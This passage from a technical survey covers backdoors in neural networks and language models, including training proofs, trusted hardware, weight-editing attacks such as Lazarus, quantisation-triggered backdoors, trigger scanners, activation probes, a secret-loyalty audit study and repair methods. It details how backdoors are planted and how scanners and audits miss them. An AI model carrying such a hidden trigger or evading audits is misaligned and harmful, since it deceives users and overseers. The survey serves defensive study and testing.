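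Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. The proof would stop a trainer from inflating a benchmark score, but it does little against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can still score well on texts that don't contain the trigger.

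### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates programs and data from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator can't read or change them. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a hash of a program when it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare this hash with that of the reviewed training program before trusting the output.

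Until recently, this protection was mostly available on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for older equipment. A protected processor holds the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and rechecks a random sample of the GPU's work. Newer GPUs have their own protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection added 10% to 13% to the cost of training models with about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs.

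In an earlier academic study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, averaging 8.68 times on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a fairly small language model, took 41.6 times as long to train, or about three times as long once they sent the data in larger chunks. In both studies, encrypting the traffic between GPUs was the main cause of the slowdown. The studies used different models and software, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company, Confidential.ai, so a buyer should measure the slowdown on its own system. Neither study tested more than a handful of GPUs. *Atlas* (2025), a framework that uses trusted hardware to record a model's history, leaves training across several machines to future work.

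| Method | Extra cost | Largest model shown | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation | 4 billion parameters, of which 25 million trained | Honest limits and a majority of honest verifiers |
| Replay, Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters | A sealed program on the trainer's own machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof, in Xia and colleagues | About 1,000 times the plain step | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | The cryptography and the conversion to whole numbers |
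| Trusted hardware, Asad and Grunseid | 10% to 13% | About 43 billion parameters | The chip makers and their security |

Trusted hardware is the most practical choice for a company that wants to verify the full training of a large model now. But a flaw in the chip can undermine every attestation. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and Lee and colleagues excluded side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. A company that already relies on the same manufacturers may accept this risk. Rival governments checking each other's training runs probably would not, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer cryptography.

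### Poison in the declared data

Like any other provenance claim, a proof that W = A(D, r) does not rule out a backdoor, even if it allows no tolerance and requires no trusted parties. If the filters missed poison in D, or the reviewers approved malicious code in A, the proof is still valid but the model has a backdoor. Seddik and colleagues build this limit into their definition, under which a trainer who truthfully declares a poisoned batch passes the check.

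A proof of the training run strengthens the other checks by showing that the model learned from the same data that the filters examined. Without it, an insider could let the filters inspect one dataset and then train on another. Liu and Sharma's system can also show whether a particular piece of text was part of a training run, so if someone discovers a poisoned document years later, a developer could find out which models had learned from it.

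## Checking the weights after training

A proof of the training run covers the weights only until training ends. After that, people copy, store and upload the model file, and others fine-tune, merge or compress it before use. Anyone who can overwrite the file during this process can plant a backdoor without changing the training data, code or log.

### Ways to change a finished model

An attacker can edit the weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining. Dumford and Scheirer planted backdoors in image classifiers this way in 2020. BadEdit, from 2024, extended the idea to language models by adapting a technique for correcting individual facts a model has learned. In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

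Other tampered models behave well until the user modifies them. Many users quantise a language model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. Quantisation rounds many different weight values to the same one, so two files that behave differently at full precision can become the same model after rounding. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), attacks that exploit this began with image classifiers and later spread to language models. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run models on their own computers. In their headline result, quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models that never confused friend and foe in full-precision tests did so up to 85% of the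 time once quantised. Many of these models misbehave on ordinary inputs after rounding, so quantisation itself acts as the trigger.

In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models that turn harmful whether they are quantised, pruned (stripped of some weights to save memory) or merged with another model. The attack success rate reached at least 20% in 137 of 156 combinations of model, target behaviour and modification. Twenty per cent is a low threshold, but a user who tested only the original file would have had no warning.

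Fine-tuning on clean data can also activate a backdoor, although developers often hope it will weaken one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, planted a backdoor in an image model. Its trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. This held on five datasets that the attacker had not used. Anyone who adapts or compresses a downloaded model therefore needs to test the version they will deploy.

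An attacker can also change the weights in memory while the model is running, without altering the stored file. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, and rapidly accessing one row of a chip can disturb the charges in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. Rakin, He and Fan found in 2020 that flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in an image classifier's weights made it assign 92% of triggered images to a chosen class. Checking the stored file can't reveal this attack, so the operator would have to check the weights in memory at intervals, or use error-correcting memory, which repairs most isolated flips.

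### Lazarus

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed how small a hand edit can be. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor in a language-model agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. (This is a different Zeng from the one behind Narcissus and Meta-Sift.)

The attacker must be able to change the model's weights before deployment, but needs no control over the agent software, its instructions or the computer it runs on. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the attacker could be an insider, someone with a stolen account or a way into the build system, or anyone who publishes a modified model on a public repository. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

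The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers edited only seven neurons, out of more than 12,000 in one layer. The edited neurons have almost no effect until the trigger appears in the user's request or later in a tool's output. They then make the model write a command chosen by the attacker, which the agent runs with its own permissions. A short command can download and start a much longer program, so the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than the size of the edit.

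In tests with a harmless command, the edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The success rate was still about 99% when the model wrote freely instead of predicting the next words of a recording. With one kind of trigger, however, the command also appeared in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions, about three of 2,169.

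The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. An edit of six neurons worked 51.0% of the time when the researchers fitted it to 23 recorded sessions, and 83.7% with about 2,400. On the smaller model, fitting to 23 sessions had given a success rate of 98.8%. Success also depended on the agent software, because each program expects commands in its own format. On three agents, a single edit produced a complete, correctly formatted command 26%, 75% and 40% of the time. These figures measure how often the model writes the command, not how often a whole attack succeeds.

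The edits barely changed Qwen's benchmark scores. Its average score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in the worse of two edited versions, and its score on the 2026 competition hardly changed. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, that gap could easily be chance, so comparing scores would not have exposed the edit.

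TechRadar reports in *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea for such an attack in February 2026. The team shared it with security staff at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months testing it and developing defences. Zeng and colleagues conclude that coding assistants make such attacks easier to engineer but can also help defenders look for them.

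### Finding an edit without the original

To test whether a defender could find the edit without a clean copy of the model, the researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unmodified public ones. Two AI auditors examined each checkpoint separately. They had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, but were not told the trigger, the command or the location of any edit.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
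|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unmodified | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unmodified | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely flagged an unmodified model, so a flag is worth following up. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a model is unmodified, because GPT-6 Astra never rated a checkpoint as clean and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rated 47 of the 114 modified checkpoints as clean.

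The researchers also built an automatic detector, which computes five numbers from the weights. Two of these, suggested by an AI agent, measure whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. The other three measure traces that this method of editing tends to leave. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint. After training on 151 checkpoints, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited ones in a separate test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The agent's two measures alone caught just as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean ones.

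Because the test used so few checkpoints, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 77% to 98% for the detection rate and from 2% to 26% for the false-positive rate. If tampered models are rare, most of the detector's alarms will be false. The test was also fairly easy. All the edited checkpoints came from one method applied to three base models, so the detector had trained on checkpoints closely resembling those it had to detect. Zeng and colleagues say that detection still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

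There is a mathematical reason to expect traces, at least from edits that use exactly one neuron for each token of the command. Each neuron in this layer has three lists of weights. Let a, b and c be their lengths as vectors. Zeng and colleagues prove that every edited neuron then satisfies

a × b × c ≥ γ / S,

where γ measures the strength of the edit's effects on the output, and S depends on the size of the layer's inputs. An edit with strong effects therefore can't keep all three lists small. This supports a simple check that flags any neuron whose product is too large, provided that honest neurons stay below the threshold. It is not a guarantee for the five-number detector.

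### Comparing with the base model

Without the original model for comparison, it can be hard even for a capable auditor to tell whether a strange neuron is a sign of tampering or a normal result of training. In an exploratory trial, an AI agent mistook a natural quirk in an unmodified model for an edit and reported that the model had been tampered with. Another agent found all seven edited neurons in the tampered version, but its prompt had accidentally given the location of one.

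A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. This cancels out the original's natural quirks and leaves only the changes. If the supplier says the model is unmodified, any difference is a reason to reject it.

If the supplier says the model is a fine-tune, the defender has to look at how its weights differ from the base model's. Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update, as Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus-style backdoor changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

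Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, each with a weight vector of length 1. A fine-tune moves every vector by 0.01, and an attacker then moves seven of them by 1. The squared changes sum to about 12,000 × 0.01² = 1.2 for the fine-tune and 7 × 1² = 7 for the attacker's edit. The seven edited neurons account for about 85% of the total squared change, so they stand out even though the attacker hid the edit inside a fine-tune.

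This comparison is less useful against a backdoor that comes from poisoned fine-tuning data, as in Kerkoporta, because training on that data can change weights broadly and the result may look like any other fine-tune. Some researchers therefore compare what happens inside the two models when they process text. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described in Transformer Circuits Thread a way to track how a model's internal features change between checkpoints, and tried it on sleeper agents. Sachin Kumar uses a related method that compares the activations of a base model with those of its fine-tuned descendant (AI Engineer, 2026). Both methods still need a base model to compare with.

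Sometimes no trusted base exists. An uploader can name the wrong base or none, and a model trained from scratch has no base. Someone may also have tampered with the declared base itself, in which case both copies contain the backdoor and subtraction cancels it. A developer can use earlier checkpoints from its own training run if an insider could not rewrite those too, and proofs about the run can help authenticate the checkpoints. An outside user has to rely on detectors that don't need a trusted base and on searches for unknown triggers. Zeng and colleagues also recommend limiting an agent's permissions, logging its actions and requiring approval for the consequential ones.

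Quantisation-activated attacks are unusual because the tampered full-precision model can serve as a reference. Although the attacker has altered its weights, it still behaves harmlessly, and *ReQOR* (2026) uses it to guide repairs to the quantised copy.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance attestations

Before comparing a model with its original, a defender has to establish that the original is genuine. A hash can show that two files are identical, but it doesn't identify who made them. If an attacker breaks into a repository and replaces both a model and the hash published beside it, the new pair will match.

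A developer can digitally sign a model by listing the hashes of all its files and signing the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement about the model's history, such as its base model and how it was fine-tuned.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed these exact files and that the files have not changed since. It does not prove that the model is safe. If an insider makes a Lazarus edit before the company signs the model, the signature will be valid even though the model contains a backdoor. Someone who steals the key can also sign any files they like. Checking the signature verifies the files only at that moment, so Zeng and colleagues recommend further integrity checks after a model arrives.

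A signature on the original doesn't cover later versions either. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every fine-tune needs a new measurement and signature, linked to those of the base model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured the same problem in quantised copies. The developer may sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantised copy made by a third party. The third party can sign that copy too, but its signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. To show that, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

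Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation reliably. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Different settings can change how numbers are rounded and so produce a different file. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, so the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping.

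Accepting an approximate match would let some tampering go undetected. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical check missed a targeted edit. A Lazarus edit changes a far smaller share of a model than 0.2%. Even an exact match does not protect against the attack by Egashira and colleagues, which relies on correctly quantising a model that was already malicious.

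Signing tools are available in 2026, but no good count exists of how many public models are signed. Sigstore, an open signing project, and NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue sign the hashes of released files. Attestation is less settled. CycloneDX has a format for listing a model's components, and C2PA, a provenance standard first developed for media, now covers models and training data. A proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would record hashes of the original weights, the quantised copy and the tool that made it, but it is still one contributor's draft. Ordinary software is far ahead. Independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, whereas none of the 198 GGUF repositories recorded enough information for the same kind of check.

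## Scanning a finished model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model without its training data or a trusted original can still search the model for a trigger. Too many patterns are possible to try one by one, so scanners look for side effects of the backdoor. In many backdoored image classifiers, for example, a small change to any image makes the model assign it to one particular class.

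### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect in a method called trigger inversion. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. Making a clean network classify every image as "bird" takes a large patch, but if the network has a backdoor that targets "bird", a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough.

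A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it completely). Applied to an image x, it produces

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(f(A(x)), t) + λ · |m|, averaged over the clean images.

The first term is the network's loss with t as the correct answer, so it is low when the patch works. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the patch working on more than 99% of the images. Fractional mask values let the method improve the patch in small steps, much as training improves weights.

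The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether any is abnormally small, the method takes each size's distance from the median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and

anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median size and its index is above 2.

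Suppose a search over ten classes gives these sizes, with a median of 71:

| | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 76 | 91 | 14 | 64 | 70 | 60 | 72 | 52 | 80 | 85 |
| Distance from median | 5 | 20 | 57 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 14 |

The MAD is 10, so the denominator is about 14.8. The index for "bird" is 57/14.8, or 3.8, and the method flags it. "Horse" has the next smallest mask, but its index is only 1.3.

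Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. In the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the recovered patch was in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two, the patch was in a different place and less than a fifth of the trigger's size, but it still activated the backdoor. The rule also flagged some classes that were not targets. In a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces, it flagged 23 such classes along with the real target.

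The search is slow because it has to run once per class. Scanning the face network took 5.2 hours, and Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising classes early. On larger networks, a full search could take up to 17 days.

### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, fixed, aimed at few classes and effective on images of every class. If the "bird" patch in the example had needed 45 pixels instead of 14, its index would have been 1.8 and the network would have passed the scan. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the largest trigger the method could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for faces.

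Backdoors are also harder to detect when many classes are targets, because small masks are then no longer unusual. With 43 classes of traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than eight were targets. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person inspecting the patches could have noticed them.

A trigger that works only on images from one class is harder to find, because no small patch makes the model assign images from all the other classes to the target class. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43.

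WaNet's warps and sample-specific triggers break the assumption more completely, since they change pixels all over the image and no fixed patch reproduces them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that triggered images produce nearly the same values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images show. Their method trains a second network to transform images so that they still look similar, give those neurons nearly constant values and are classified as the target class. If the transformation succeeds on more than 80% of images, the method flags the model.

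The new method's detection accuracy averaged 93% across the tests. Among 20 digit classifiers, ten of them backdoored with WaNet, it caught nine of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. Four older inversion methods caught between three and seven. The new method still assumes that the triggered image resembles the original and that the backdoor occupies few neurons.

### Classifiers that judge whole models

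A defender can also train a classifier to detect backdoored models without searching for the trigger. The defender trains many clean and backdoored models as examples, measures the same features of each, and trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses each model's outputs on a fixed set of artificial images as the features.

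Other scanners use only the weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look at the final layer of an image classifier, which computes a score for each class i as

score = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where h is the image's representation, wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. A trigger shifts the representation from h to h + d. For the target class t to beat every other class j on a triggered image,

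(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · d + (bₜ − bⱼ)

must be positive. On most images the first term favours the correct class, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by aligning wₜ with the shift or by raising bₜ, and either can leave the target class with unusual numbers. Yu and colleagues combine several measures of this and compare them with the values found in clean models.

On a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored models and 20 types of trigger, the scanner caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model, so a public repository could check every upload. Most alarms might still be false. If one in 1,000 uploads had a backdoor, scanning 100,000 models would catch 97 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag about 950 clean ones. The flagged models would need a slower test.

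This kind of classifier learns from backdoors that its makers already know how to plant. The final-layer method also relies on one output per class, whereas a language model outputs tokens, and a harmful response can consist entirely of common tokens.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and published its results in January 2026 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the organisers trained a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to classify unseen models. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

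Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the team had reference models to compare with. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the backdoor's traces no longer stood out. Trigger inversion took far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Detectors that worked on image models also often failed on text models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. A buyer should ask for test results on the kind of model they need to scan, since a good score on traffic sign classifiers is little evidence that a detector will work on a chatbot.

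The programme also found "natural trojans", which are triggers that nobody planted. A network whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. So when inversion finds a small patch that sends all images to one class, this proves that the network has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it. The user may want to reject the model either way, but an investigator looking for a culprit needs other evidence.

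Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security challenge. They argue that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that makes part of the problem manageable (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). A scanner for a classifier can test a short list of classes, but a language model can produce almost any text. The possible triggers are also too many to test one by one, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. The Microsoft scanner narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from text the model has memorised.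 The researchers found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples and reproduce them more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, which produces text resembling the training examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
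2. It groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by how strongly the model's internal behaviour resembles a response to a trigger.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

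The ranking in step 3 uses a weighted sum of three signals, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = a · (attention to the candidate) + b · (output entropy) + c · (likelihood of the normal answer).

Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a prompt contains a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. On a chart of these weights, this appears as two separate triangles. The pattern was clearest when the target behaviour was a fixed sentence, because the model could produce it without using the rest of the prompt.

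Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response reduces entropy in this way. The last signal is the probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger, which falls sharply when the candidate activates a backdoor.

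The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that random subsets of a trigger's tokens often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words can activate a backdoor.

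The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on two target behaviours adapted from Sleeper Agents:

| Models | Number tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 (83.3%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Zero false positives is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models the true rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The scan missed five models with the fixed sentence. The second step failed to isolate the trigger in two of them, and the ranking placed pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger in the other three.

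The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the fixed sentence were poisoned, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model with a trigger in about 5% of its training examples, checked it for leaks, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned ones. A Lazarus-style edit may leave nothing to leak, because the attacker changes the weights without training the model on poisoned examples.

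The scanner's last step has to recognise misbehaviour, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour is true only of the first two steps. To detect the fixed sentence, the last step checked whether unrelated questions suddenly received similar answers. To detect insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws and flagged the model if a candidate trigger more than doubled their frequency. A backdoor that did something else, such as quietly favouring one company, would need another test.

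Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they can reach only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

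### Activation probes

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, can reveal misbehaviour even if nobody knows the trigger. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on the models from Sleeper Agents. They compared activations on pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The average difference gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations on a new prompt lie along it.

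According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUROC above 99%, even with generic pairs that contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model misbehaves scores higher than a randomly chosen one on which it doesn't, so random scores would give 50%.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't solve the scanning problem, because the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. A tester who never enters the trigger will see nothing unusual. The probe is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker supplies the trigger. It may also fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

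*LLM Forensics* (2026) tested internal signals on a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of recurring features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender can't decide what to remove based on good detection alone. The researchers also knew the triggers when they looked for these features, and a real defender would not know them.

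Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method that needs neither the trigger nor examples of bad behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by

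Σ ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖ over all layers,

where h stands for each model's activations. A large difference means that the suspect model is doing something the copy didn't learn.

The larger set doesn't have to contain the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce larger differences. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts ranked high. The ranking scored 0.48, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.18 for a random order. A variant that compares only the directions of the activations, not their sizes, scored 0.78. A copy of a sleeper agent, whose trigger was a literal string, scored 0.40 with both methods, the lowest of the eight backdoored models. An arbitrary string has few related subjects for a test set to include. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection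 would contain some. A defender with a narrower collection might get no warning.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Scanners that look for a repeated phrase will find little when the trigger is a situation. In May 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested whether auditors could find such a backdoor by talking to the model. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, the principal. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the principal if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

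The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level, they tried five techniques with prepared prompts, including asking direct questions, starting the model's answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation.

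| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate, by technique and model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Confirmation only |

The auditors found nothing in 1,350 responses at the first three levels. At level 4, the average was under 5%. Petri, a program that holds longer conversations with a model for an auditor, was no better at distinguishing the loyal models from untouched ones at these levels.

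At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's audits. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, so a single such answer is weak evidence of trained loyalty. Comparing results across politicians worked better. On the middle-sized model, prepared prompts produced the behaviour 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

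An auditor could in theory run this comparison for every plausible principal and condition, but 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits per combination would require 200,000 audits. The auditors had no access to weights or activations, so the study did not test whether a probe would have done better.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three poison rates. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of concern.

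| Poison rate | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. One correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the method didn't require knowing the principal. But these conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were easier to spot than subtler poison would be. The monitor also gave its highest rating to about 2% of the ordinary conversations. At that rate, a pretraining set of 260 million documents would produce about five million false alarms, so the method suits smaller post-training datasets. It also can't help someone who has only the finished model.

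## Removing a backdoor and confirming that it is gone

An owner whose model fails a scan can discard it, retrain it from scratch or try to repair it. Repair is often the only practical choice, because the owner may not have the original training data or the money to train again. Most repairs need only a small set of clean examples and often stop the original trigger from working, but confirming that the backdoor is gone is harder.

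### Four ways to repair a network

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the network on clean data, which may change the weights behind the backdoor enough to disable it. But fine-tuning does little to push those weights to change, because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

Fine-Pruning (2018) relies on the fact that some neurons in a backdoored network respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest to recover any lost accuracy. This should work if the backdoor has its own neurons, but any backdoor neurons that also help recognise ordinary images will be active on clean data and survive the pruning.

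Neural attention distillation, or NAD, trains the network to imitate a better-behaved copy of itself. The defender first fine-tunes a copy on clean data to serve as a teacher. The backdoored network then trains on the clean data too, minimising

classification loss + λ · (distance between its attention maps and the teacher's).

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image, and λ sets the weight given to the imitation. If the teacher ignores the trigger after fine-tuning, the network learns to ignore it too, but a teacher that still has the backdoor can pass it on.

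The fourth repair, unlearning, trains the network directly against the backdoor. The defender reconstructs the trigger by inversion, adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the network on them. This depends on finding the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports that unlearning with Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of BadNets from 93.8% to 2.0%. Blended triggers, WaNet's warps and two other kinds worked exactly as often as before, which suggests that the method found nothing to unlearn. A later method, I-BAU, alternates between looking for changes to images that fool the network and training the network to resist them, without trying to reconstruct the real trigger.

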